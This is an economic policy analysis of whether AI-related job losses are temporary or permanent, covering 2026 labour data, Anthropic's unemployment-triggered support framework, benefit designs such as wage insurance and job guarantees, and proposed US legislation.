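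Unemployment then fell to 5 percent by late 2015 and 3.5 percent in 2019, without any retraining effort large enough to explain the change. Ayşegül Şahin and colleagues (2014) estimated that mismatch between job seekers and vacancies across industries and occupations had caused at most about a third of the earlier rise in unemployment. Employers who received many applications for each job had probably also been slow to fill their vacancies. Kocherlakota changed his mind and argued for more stimulus.

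The recovery was so slow that even a patient observer could have mistaken a temporary loss of jobs for a permanent one. Five years after the peak, about 77 percent of Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job, compared with 80 percent before the recession, and the share did not return to 80 percent until 2019. Even then, the loss was permanent for many individuals and for some towns exposed to Chinese imports.

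### Signals that separate the cases

A high unemployment rate is compatible with every kind of job loss. Other measures should behave differently depending on the cause.

| Signal | Ordinary slump | Permanent loss for one occupation | Permanent loss for the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers who find new jobs | Fewer in most occupations, then more | Fewer from that occupation | Fewer from most occupations, even as output grows |
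| Pay in their new jobs | Lower, especially at first | Lower for those who change occupation | Lower in most occupations and still falling |
| Vacancies | Few | Many, in other kinds of work | Few, even as output grows |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 working or looking for work | Dips, then recovers | Falls where the occupation was common | Keeps falling |
| Labour's share of national income | Often rises at first | Changes little | Keeps falling |

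Comparing vacancies with unemployment helps to identify a mismatch, but it cannot distinguish a slump from a permanent loss of jobs across the economy, since jobs are scarce in both. Labour's share of income is more useful for that. In a recession, profits usually fall faster than wages, so labour's share tends to rise. If machines were replacing people, output and profits would grow while total pay fell behind. A falling share is not enough to show that this is happening, because the American share has drifted down since about 2000 and economists disagree about why.

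Another test, based on the experience of the 1960s, is whether employers hire more when spending rises. If tax cuts or lower interest rates led to more output and higher profits but hardly any hiring, that would be much stronger evidence of permanent job loss than a high unemployment rate.

Most of these signals arrive late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys displaced workers only every two years, and it takes several more years to learn whether their pay recovers. Hiring data arrive sooner, and most of the 2026 evidence about AI comes from them.

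### Young workers in 2026

The most detailed American evidence is in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month and divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace:

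0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, and base pay showed little sign of change. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth.

Economists at Google attributed the gap to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). But it grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent a year later, long after rates had peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They acknowledge that some of it appeared before ChatGPT. It also shrinks when they allow for differences in education, and is smaller in national surveys.

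The French pattern is similar. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Terminations had also fallen, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

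Suppose a firm of 100 people normally loses 20 a year and hires 20. If only 14 leave and it hires 14, it still employs 100 people but hires six fewer newcomers than usual. This could be because AI does the work those six would have done, or because staff are afraid to leave their jobs, in which case hiring might recover with the economy.

A Statistics Canada study found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, as CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported in November. The study compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026.

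| Jobs held by Canadians aged 15 to 29 | Hiring rate in 2022 | Hiring rate in 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low exposure to AI | 4.0% | 3.3% | −18% |
| More vulnerable to replacement by AI | 3.2% | 3.0% | −6% |

If AI were the main cause, the larger fall should have been in the vulnerable jobs. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, also pointed to American tariffs, changes in immigration and firms that had hired too many programmers during the pandemic. The Canadian and American results are not strictly comparable, since one measures hiring and the other employment, and the broad Canadian categories could hide losses in particular occupations.

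None of these studies can yet show whether the loss to the young people who missed out is temporary or permanent. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9 percent less at first and caught up within about ten years, partly by moving to better employers. Today's graduates may do the same. But if AI has taken over the junior work that used to lead into an occupation, a stronger economy might not bring those jobs back.

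Genre and Parpais report on an early 2026 Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms. Firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years but did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. This gives some reason for concern, because the temporary view relies partly on lower prices to create demand for workers. If prices do not fall, that effect will be weak, although owners and workers could still spend their higher incomes on other things.

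### Employers' stated reasons for layoffs

Layoff announcements are less informative than hiring rates, though they get more attention. US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, the most in any month since May (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 28 percent of them to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). That is about 21,000, up from 1,265 in October. Companies' need for workers cannot have changed that much in a month, so a few large announcements must account for most of the increase.

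In the first eleven months of 2026, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, 160 percent more than in the same period of 2025, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Blumenfeld reports that total announced cuts fell by 41 percent over the same period. Goldman's Briggs says US employers eliminate about 29 million jobs in a normal year. If that is right, the cuts attributed to AI were about half a percent of that number.

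An employer's explanation is also weak evidence of why jobs were cut. Some executives may prefer to tell investors about AI rather than falling sales, while others may avoid mentioning AI to protect the company's reputation. Some announcements concern cuts that are years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

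Andy Challenger, whose firm compiled the November figures, said that insurers and makers of consumer products were now joining technology companies in citing AI as a reason for job cuts. This trend deserves more attention than the monthly total, because displacement across many industries would make it harder for workers to find jobs by changing industry.

### Anthropic's three levels of support

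Anthropic's framework ties government support to the unemployment rate. The company has an interest in how governments respond because it sells AI that could replace workers, but it has set out the choice between temporary and permanent support unusually clearly.

| Unemployment | Situation | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Near 5% | Overall figures look normal, but many people are changing jobs | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain staff |
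| Near 10% | As bad as a severe recession | Longer unemployment insurance, help for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people without other support |
| Above past peaks | Record output alongside high unemployment that lasts | Long-term income support, new taxes, possibly a UBI or a public wealth fund |

For the highest level, Anthropic lists options to study but does not yet recommend specific new taxes or ways to redistribute the money. It wants the investment accounts to start immediately because they take a long time to grow. At 5 percent a year, $10,000 becomes about $16,300 after ten years and $26,500 after twenty. A government that waited for proof of permanent job loss would miss most of that growth.

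Anthropic also warns that some measures suited to a passing shock could "make matters worse" in a lasting one, because they would strengthen the link between income and employment when society may need to loosen it. For example, a tax credit for retaining staff keeps a team together in a short slump until customers return. But if customers never need the team again, the state pays the firm to keep people in work that machines do more cheaply, while people without an employer get nothing from it. The firm and its staff would have good reason to lobby for the credit to continue.

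The framework is not entirely consistent on this point. Anthropic would expand wage insurance at the highest level of unemployment, although only people who find jobs can receive it. Expanding it would still make sense if job loss were severe but incomplete, though it would do little for people no employer would hire.

### Would the unemployment rate work as a trigger?

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because people understand it and governments measure it regularly. In its announcement of the framework, it called high unemployment during rapid growth the "single strongest signal" that much of society is not sharing in the gains. Anthropic would also watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income, but sets no thresholds for them.

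The unemployment rate counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose a country has a labour force of 170 million, of whom 7 million are unemployed, and another 15 million workers lose their jobs to AI and find no new ones.

| Displaced workers who stop looking | Unemployed | Labour force | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 million | 170 million | 12.9% |
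| 10 million | 12 million | 160 million | 7.5% |
| All 15 million | 7 million | 155 million | 4.5% |

Employment falls by 15 million in every row, but the unemployment rate passes 10 percent only if the people who lost their jobs keep looking for work. If they all stop looking, the rate stays below 5 percent. Pressure to retire early or claim disability insurance could therefore keep the trigger from switching on.

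Recent figures show this weakness on a small scale. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that US employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but unemployment fell to 4.0 percent because the labour force shrank by 178,000. Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026) reports that Canada's unemployment rate fell from 6.7 to 6.4 percent while the share of people with jobs stayed at 60.5 percent. Neither case is evidence that AI is displacing workers whom the unemployment rate misses. One month's figures are unreliable, and the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, the United States needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

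Pay can also fall without the unemployment rate rising, as in Korinek and Suh's scenarios, where people keep working while their wages collapse. US hourly earnings rose by 3.0 percent in the year to November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), while prices rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October, so real pay was falling slightly even with unemployment at 4 percent. Inflation can explain this without AI, but a similar fall that lasted for years would be a serious warning.

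Young people who cannot find a first job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, because they have no work record. Anthropic would offer them monthly payments after a documented job search, but only once unemployment is near 10 percent. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured had already reached 19 percent when unemployment was a little over 4 percent.

A trigger can also switch on for the wrong reason. In April 2020 the pandemic pushed US unemployment to 14.8 percent, the highest rate since the 1930s. A rule that started permanent support when unemployment passed its earlier peaks would have started it then, but by September 2021 the rate was below 5 percent. Anthropic describes its highest level as sustained unemployment with record output, and a workable trigger would need both conditions.

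America's existing Extended Benefits programme works in a short slump but can end too early in a long one, because it generally requires a state's unemployment to be both high and clearly higher than in the previous two years. If a state's rate rises from 4 to 8 percent and stays there, it passes the second test at first. Two years later it fails, because 8 percent is no longer an increase, and the extra weeks of benefits stop although jobs are as scarce as before. After the Great Recession, Congress let states look back three years for this reason.

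The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job would be a better main trigger, with real wages as a second. It falls when people lose their jobs, whether or not they keep looking for work, and population ageing affects it much less than it affects total employment. A government relying on it would still have mistaken the long slump after 2009 for something more permanent, so it could use this measure to see that people need support before it could judge how long they will need it.

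### Deciding before the answer is known

Suppose a government must decide whether to continue support for displaced workers. If it ends the support and the job loss proves permanent, people fall into poverty, a harm of 80. If it continues the support and the job loss proves temporary, some people return to work later than they could have, a harm of 20. Only the ratio of the two numbers matters.

If p is the probability that the loss is permanent, ending support has an expected cost of 80p, and keeping it has an expected cost of 20(1 − p). The government should keep the support if

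80p > 20(1 − p), or p > 20 / (20 + 80) = 0.20

It should therefore continue even when it thinks the loss is probably temporary, as long as the chance that the loss is permanent is above 20 percent. Homeowners buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though they don't expect a fire.

People who fear a culture of dependence should replace the 20 with a higher number, because they believe the payments also lead recipients to work less after the payments stop, and lead recipients' children and neighbours to work less.

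| Cost of wrongly keeping support | What it might include | Keep support if permanence is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Less work while payments last | 20% |
| 40 | Less work for years afterwards as well | 33% |
| 80 | The effects also spread to children and neighbours | 50% |
| 320 | Most people who could live on benefits do so, as in Lindbeck's worst case | 80% |

Much of the disagreement about support is therefore about this number, and the evidence puts some limits on it. In the Manitoba experiment, each person who stopped working may have led another 0.3 people to stop, which would raise the cost from 20 to about 29 and the threshold to 26 percent. A 5 percent chance of the worst case would, by itself, raise the expected cost from 20 to 35 (0.05 × 320 + 0.95 × 20) and the threshold to 30 percent. To justify a threshold of 80 percent, one would have to think the worst case almost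 certain, and nothing in the research on families and neighbours supports that.

The figure of 80 may also be too low. Children whose fathers lost their jobs earned less as adults, and severe poverty would probably add to the damage. If a fuller count doubled both figures, to 160 and 40, the threshold would stay at 20 percent.

New evidence should change the probability. Suppose the government starts with a 10 percent chance of permanent loss across the economy. It then finds that participation and labour's share have both fallen for three years while output grew. If it would expect to see that in 60 percent of permanent cases and 15 percent of temporary ones, the new probability is

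(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.31

This is enough to keep support if the threshold is 20 percent, but not if it is 50 percent. The 2026 data on young workers would change the estimate much less, because a fall in junior hiring is about as likely in a temporary transition as in a permanent one. The data are more relevant to decisions about particular occupations, where the probability of permanent loss can be high even when it is low for the economy as a whole.

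The calculation assumes that support does not affect the signals. In Ljungqvist and Sargent's theory it does, because a generous benefit keeps people out of work, and a government could then wrongly conclude that the jobs are gone. Vacancy data can help avoid this mistake. If claims stay high while employers cannot fill jobs that claimants could do, the benefit is a more likely cause than a lack of demand for labour.

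The cost of each mistake also depends on how quickly a government can correct it. For example, wrongly keeping support might cost 20 a year and wrongly ending it 80 a year. If legislators review support every year, the threshold for keeping it is 20 percent. But if support, once continued, lasts four years because nobody dares to end it, while a wrongful cut can be reversed after one, wrongly keeping it costs 80 and the threshold rises to 50 percent. Someone who thinks dependence is rare but doubts that politicians would end unneeded support could therefore reach the same conclusion as someone who fears a culture of dependence.

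## Benefit designs meant to limit dependence

Time limits and work requirements reliably cut the number of people who receive benefits, but they have usually raised employment much less. Wage insurance has produced the most promising American results for displaced workers, although trials in Canada and Germany found little effect. Most of these designs work by getting people into jobs sooner, so they are much less useful if there are no jobs.

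### Time limits

A time limit can change behaviour long before anyone reaches it. Suppose a mother may draw welfare for a total of 24 months, and only until her youngest child turns 18. If that child is three, she could need help at any point in the next 15 years, so she has a reason to take a job now and save her months for an emergency. If the child is 17, she has only a year of eligibility left and no reason to save her months.

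Jeffrey Grogger and Charles Michalopoulos (2003) used differences in the ages of families' children to isolate the effect of a time limit in Florida, where an experiment randomly assigned families to old or new welfare rules. Most families under the new rules could draw benefits for 24 months in any five years. Families with young children reduced their welfare use the most. Grogger and Michalopoulos estimated that the limit alone would have cut welfare use by about 16 percent before any family reached it. Families who save months of benefits for later are planning years ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that welfare had made them passive.

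The 1996 reform set a five-year limit on cash welfare across the country. Grogger attributed about an eighth of the fall in welfare use after 1993 to time limits, but only about 7 percent of the rise in single mothers' employment. A larger tax credit for low-paid workers had a greater effect. During the deep recession that followed, the number of unemployed Americans doubled between 2007 and 2010, while the number of families on cash welfare rose by less than a fifth. Time limits were only part of the reason for this small rise, because the federal government had also fixed the size of its grants to the states.

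Unemployment insurance has a much shorter limit. After Missouri cut the maximum duration of benefits in 2011, Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas (2018) estimated that each month of lost eligibility brought people back to work a little over a week sooner. But cutting benefits may also lead people into worse jobs. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that wages and the quality of job matches declined when North Carolina reduced both the amount and the duration of its benefits in 2013. *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation* (Brollo 2024) likewise found that unemployment insurance helped workers displaced by automation find better matches.

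A time limit therefore suits a temporary job loss if it allows enough time for a proper job search. When the loss is permanent, the limit only determines when payments end. If the 54-year-old translator found no work at all, a five-year limit would leave her without support from 59 until her pension began at 67.

### Work requirements

A work requirement makes a benefit conditional on working, training or looking for a job. It may push some recipients into work, but it can also take the benefit away from people who are working and fail to prove it.

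In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring adults aged 30 to 49 on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to report 80 hours of work or similar activity a month. More than 18,000 people lost their coverage before a federal judge stopped the requirement in March 2019. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues (2019) compared this age group with other age groups and other states and found no rise in employment. More than 95 percent of the people subject to the requirement already met it or should have been exempt.

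The high share of recipients who already complied or were exempt explains much of the result. Among 1,000 recipients, they would number 950. If one in ten of them made a mistake with the paperwork, 95 would lose their insurance, nearly twice as many as the 50 people whose behavior the rule was meant to change.

Food aid has a similar rule, which limits many adults without young children to three months of help in three years unless they work or train for 80 hours a month. Colin Gray and colleagues (2023) compared people in Virginia on either side of 50, the age at which the rule then stopped applying. The rule cut participation in food aid by 53 percent among those it covered and had no detectable effect on employment.

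Work requirements did better in cash welfare. In the 1990s the research organisation MDRC evaluated eleven mandatory welfare-to-work programmes in randomised trials, and nearly all of them raised single parents' earnings. Most of the gains had faded by the fifth year, and families' incomes rose little because they lost benefits as they earned more. The programmes provided caseworkers and often helped pay for childcare, and many of the parents had not been working, so the requirement could affect more people.

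The 2025 US budget law extends work requirements to many more people. States that expanded Medicaid must apply an 80-hour rule to most adults without young children by January 2027, unless the federal government grants an extension. Nebraska announced that it would start in May 2026. Georgia, the closest precedent, has imposed a similar condition on newly eligible adults since July 2023. The state projected about 25,000 enrolments in the first year and got just over 4,000.

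The law's exceptions would work poorly when job losses are local. If AI led a county's main employer to close, unemployment there might rise to 7 percent while the national rate stayed at 4 percent. The state could then ask to suspend the Medicaid rule, because the threshold is 8 percent or one and a half times the national rate, whichever is lower. But most states cannot suspend the food-aid rule unless unemployment is above 10 percent, so a displaced worker could keep her health insurance and still lose her food aid.

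The Trump administration has proposed a federal rule that would require people claiming unemployment benefits to make more job searches each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits*. More searching can shorten unemployment when employers are hiring, but when people are competing for a limited number of jobs, it mainly increases the number of applications employers receive.

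### Paying everyone

A universal payment removes one cause of dependence, the loss of benefits as earnings rise. It costs more than a means-tested benefit, but the difference shrinks as more people lose their jobs.

Suppose five adults earn 0, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 dollars a month. The state can pay each of them 1,000 dollars, or a means-tested benefit that starts at 1,000 dollars and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. A flat tax on earnings funds either option. Then the people earning 2,000 and 4,000 dollars lose their jobs.

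| | Before the job losses | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost, means-tested | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Monthly cost, universal | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Tax rate needed, means-tested | 10% | 39% |
| Tax rate needed, universal | 33% | 56% |

Before the job losses, the person earning 1,000 dollars keeps 40 cents of an extra dollar under the means test, and the person earning 8,000 dollars keeps 90 cents. Both keep 67 cents under the universal payment. Paying everyone moves some of the penalty on work from low earners to high earners. After the job losses, the low earner keeps 44 cents under the universal payment but only 11 cents under the means test, where the higher tax is added to the withdrawal of benefits.

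When job loss is temporary and affects few people, a means-tested benefit or unemployment insurance is much cheaper than a universal payment, which also goes to high earners who don't need it. If most people had little or no pay, a means-tested benefit would cost almost as much as a universal one, and the means test would discourage people from doing the work that remained. In that case, a wage tax couldn't fund either benefit for long.

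### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays only people who have taken a job, so it rewards them for leaving unemployment quickly. The main American programme was for workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. If the new job paid less than 50,000 dollars a year, the programme paid half the gap between the old and new wage for up to two years, to a maximum of 10,000 dollars in total.

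Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers who were just old enough to qualify for the programme when they lost their jobs with workers who were slightly too young. Those who qualified were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be working over the next two years, and they earned about 26 percent more over four years. Most of the gain came from finding work sooner. Hyman and colleagues calculate that the programme paid for itself through higher taxes and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

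In a Canadian wage insurance trial in the mid-1990s, a random group of displaced workers was offered three-quarters of any drop in pay for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Howard Bloom and colleagues (1999) found that the offer raised full-time employment by only a few percentage points and hardly reduced unemployment claims. Germany introduced wage insurance for unemployed people aged 50 or over in 2003. Few people used it, and Andreas Ammermüller and colleagues (2006) found no clear effect on employment. Gerard van den Berg and colleagues later sent information about it to a random group of eligible people, whose employment didn't clearly rise either.

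Wage insurance is worth most to people who expect a large pay cut, and the American workers were older and came from shrinking industries. That may explain why the American results differed from Canada's, but the German scheme also served older workers. The American estimate is encouraging, though expecting gains of that size from a national programme would be unwise.

Even a successful scheme covers little of a permanent loss. The translator's pay fell from 4,000 to 2,500 dollars a month, so the American rules would have given her 750 dollars a month, and she would have reached the 10,000-dollar maximum in the fourteenth month. She will have lost 234,000 dollars in pay by the age of 67. A top-up without a time limit would protect her better, but it would give her less reason to move to a better-paid job, since she would lose half of any raise through a smaller top-up.

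If wages collapsed across the economy, wage insurance could end up providing most of a worker's income. If the translator could earn only 500 dollars a month, for example, half the gap between her old and new wages would be 1,750 dollars. The state's bill would grow as wages fell. People who could find no job would get nothing, and neither would young people who had never had a higher wage to insure.

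### Job guarantees

A job guarantee offers paid public work to anyone who wants it. People have to turn up to be paid, so nobody can use it to live without working. The work may help them keep their skills and routine.

Mark Paul, William Darity and Darrick Hamilton (2018) estimated that an American job guarantee would create the equivalent of 9.7 million full-time jobs and cost 543 billion dollars a year, or about 56,000 dollars a job. At that price, jobs for the 15 million workers whom Briggs expects AI to displace would cost 840 billion dollars a year if none of them found other work. The additional cost would be lower because the state would otherwise support many of them. Replacing a benefit of 2,500 dollars a month with such a job would cost the state about 26,000 dollars more per person each year.

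Useful work is harder to organise than one would expect from the budget. Officials have to find tasks for every applicant, close to home, and a temporary scheme has to let people leave as soon as an employer wants them. A care home cannot depend on staff who may all leave when hiring picks up. Officials may therefore choose tasks that nobody would miss, creating make-work. If they choose essential tasks instead, local governments have a reason to replace their regular employees with workers from the scheme.

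Public job schemes have a poor record of moving people into ordinary jobs. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programmes and found that public job schemes had little or no effect on participants' later employment, and sometimes reduced it. After reunification, eastern Germany lost much of its industry, and the government created hundreds of thousands of temporary public jobs. Marco Caliendo, Reinhard Hujer and Stephan Thomsen (2008) studied a later group of participants in Germany and found that, on average, the jobs did not improve their chances of regular work. Participants had less time to look for other work while they were in the scheme.

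If private jobs are not coming back, a work scheme should not be faulted for failing to lead to them. Its value then depends on whether the work is worth doing and whether participants live better. Participants in the Marienthal trial seem to have lived better, but the trial had to find work for only a few dozen people at a time.

American proposals are more limited than a full guarantee. *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026) describes a bill to create temporary paid jobs for the country's 2 million long-term unemployed. If all of them accepted, the jobs would cost 112 billion dollars a year, or 56,000 dollars each. The columnist Edwards (2026) would let people choose public employment instead of unemployment benefits, perhaps through an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service programme. But she thinks health insurance is the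 bigger obstacle, because many Americans lose their employer's coverage along with their job. For these workers, a guaranteed job with insurance could be worth far more than its wage.

### The bills and plans of autumn 2026

Members of Congress introduced several bills on AI and job loss in 2026, many of them centred on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The most detailed plan for income support is draft legislation that Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released on 23 October. It would strengthen ordinary unemployment insurance and add help for workers who lose their jobs to AI (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026).

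Wyden's bill would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, and people could draw them for 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Displaced workers could receive up to 26 additional weeks while they retrained, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). A separate jobseeker's allowance would cover people outside the insurance system, such as gig workers. In the 2025 bill on which Wyden based this one, the allowance also covered people entering the labour force, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Bennet (2025). That would help young people who cannot find a first job, whatever the unemployment rate.

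The Senate Finance Committee's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would set the weekly benefit at 75 percent or more of a worker's weekly pay in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the average wage. If a state with an average wage of 1,200 dollars a week chose the lowest rate and maximum allowed, someone who had earned 1,000 dollars a week would get 750, and someone who had earned 2,000 would get 800. The 75 percent rate is much higher than the 33 to 50 percent that Landais and colleagues find best, and it would not fall in a boom. The act would mainly adjust the duration of benefits, rather than the rate, to the state of the economy.

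The draft is weaker on part-time work. A state would have to ignore earnings of up to a third of the benefit, so a person on 750 dollars could earn 250 and keep the full benefit. The draft allows the state to then cut the benefit by a dollar for each further dollar earned, so her total income would be 1,000 dollars whether she earned 250 or 700. A state could also end the benefit entirely once she earned 750 dollars, leaving her 250 dollars worse off than if she had worked less. Someone who could find only part-time work, as many displaced workers might, would have a strong reason to turn down extra hours.

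The 8.5 percent threshold suits a severe recession. National unemployment has been that high in only four periods since the 1940s, and slow displacement by AI might never raise it to that level, particularly if people stop looking for work.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill puts more emphasis on new work. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of statements from Kelly's office, describes an industry-funded AI Horizon Fund that would support training, apprenticeships, new businesses and national service jobs. Sperling, who supports the bill, says the service jobs could give young people work experience when AI is pushing them out of entry-level jobs. Such jobs address the problem in the American data on young workers more directly than longer benefits do, since most of those young people were never laid off.

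Wyden would also tax data-centre operators to help pay for worker assistance. Payroll taxes, which fund most state unemployment insurance, bring in less as people lose their jobs. A tax on data centres or AI companies would tend to bring in more as AI spread, so it would suit lasting displacement better. Most of the spending in both bills is still designed for people who can move into other work. Anthropic concedes that retraining and job matching may not restore full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for labour.

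Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by the Brookings Institution, presents transition insurance as a new way to protect workers from disruption by AI. Litan has long argued for insuring pay as well as jobs. In 2001 he and Lori Kletzer proposed paying displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years after they lost their jobs. Because the two years started at the job loss, someone who found work after three months would have received 21 months of payments, and someone who took a year would have received 12.

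In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. He hopes this would bring workers into contact with unions and help them organise. This is one answer to the fear that people living on transfers would lose political power, but it works only while unions still have members whose work employers need.

Equitable Growth doubts that better unemployment insurance could cope with widespread displacement. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost three-quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified for benefits had not applied. Many part-time workers lack the earnings record to qualify, and Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay benefits for at most 12 weeks. Wyden's bill would fix some of these faults. Equitable Growth's larger objection is that the system was designed to insure people between jobs,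 not to support them while whole occupations disappear.

A separate programme for people displaced by AI would require officials to decide whether each person lost their job because of AI, a weak economy or bad management, even though the person needs the same help in each case. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours strengthening general unemployment insurance instead. So does the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, which warns that Congress might also have to keep reauthorising a stand-alone AI programme.

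In late October, Wyden's proposals were still drafts, and Blake thought they were unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled committee. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. If it passed, President Trump could still veto it.

### Whether temporary programmes become permanent

The US Congress has temporarily expanded unemployment insurance nine times, by Equitable Growth's count, and every expansion ended, although several lasted longer than planned. On 6 September 2021, more than 7 million people lost all their pandemic unemployment benefits. Opponents of generous transitional aid expect politicians to keep extending it, but the record on US unemployment benefits largely contradicts this.

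| Programme | Planned length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for low-paid workers, 1975 | One year | Congress made it permanent in 1978 |
| Longer unemployment benefits, 2008 | Nine months | Congress kept renewing them until the end of 2013 |
| Income tax cuts of 2017 | Eight years | Congress made most of them permanent in 2025 |
| Extra 600 dollars a week for the unemployed, 2020 | Four months | Ended on schedule |
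| Expanded child tax credit, 2021 | One year | Lapsed |
| Larger health insurance subsidies, 2021 | Two years | Congress renewed them once, and they lapsed at the end of 2025 |

The 2021 expansion of the child tax credit is the strongest evidence against the idea that benefits create their own political support. Congress raised the credit from 2,000 dollars a child to as much as 3,600, paid half of it in monthly instalments, and gave the full amount to parents with no earnings. The payments reached about 36 million families. Congress let the expansion lapse, partly because Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, wanted a work requirement. Child poverty, by the Census Bureau's Supplemental Poverty Measure, rose from 5.2 percent in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2022, though other pandemic aid ended in the same period.

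Six monthly payments may have been too few for families to build their lives around the money. A benefit that lasted ten years would probably be harder to end. The two programmes in the table that became permanent went mainly to people with jobs or other taxable income, whom voters rarely accuse of dependence. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that temporary aid to people without work is more likely to end too early than to become permanent.

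The United States began assistance for workers displaced by trade in 1962 and later added wage insurance. In July 2022 the programme's authorisation lapsed and the government stopped accepting new groups of workers, two years before Hyman and colleagues published their evidence that the wage insurance had worked. The lapse weakens the argument for ending support at the first sign of recovery, and it also gives displaced workers less reason to trust a promise of long-term help.
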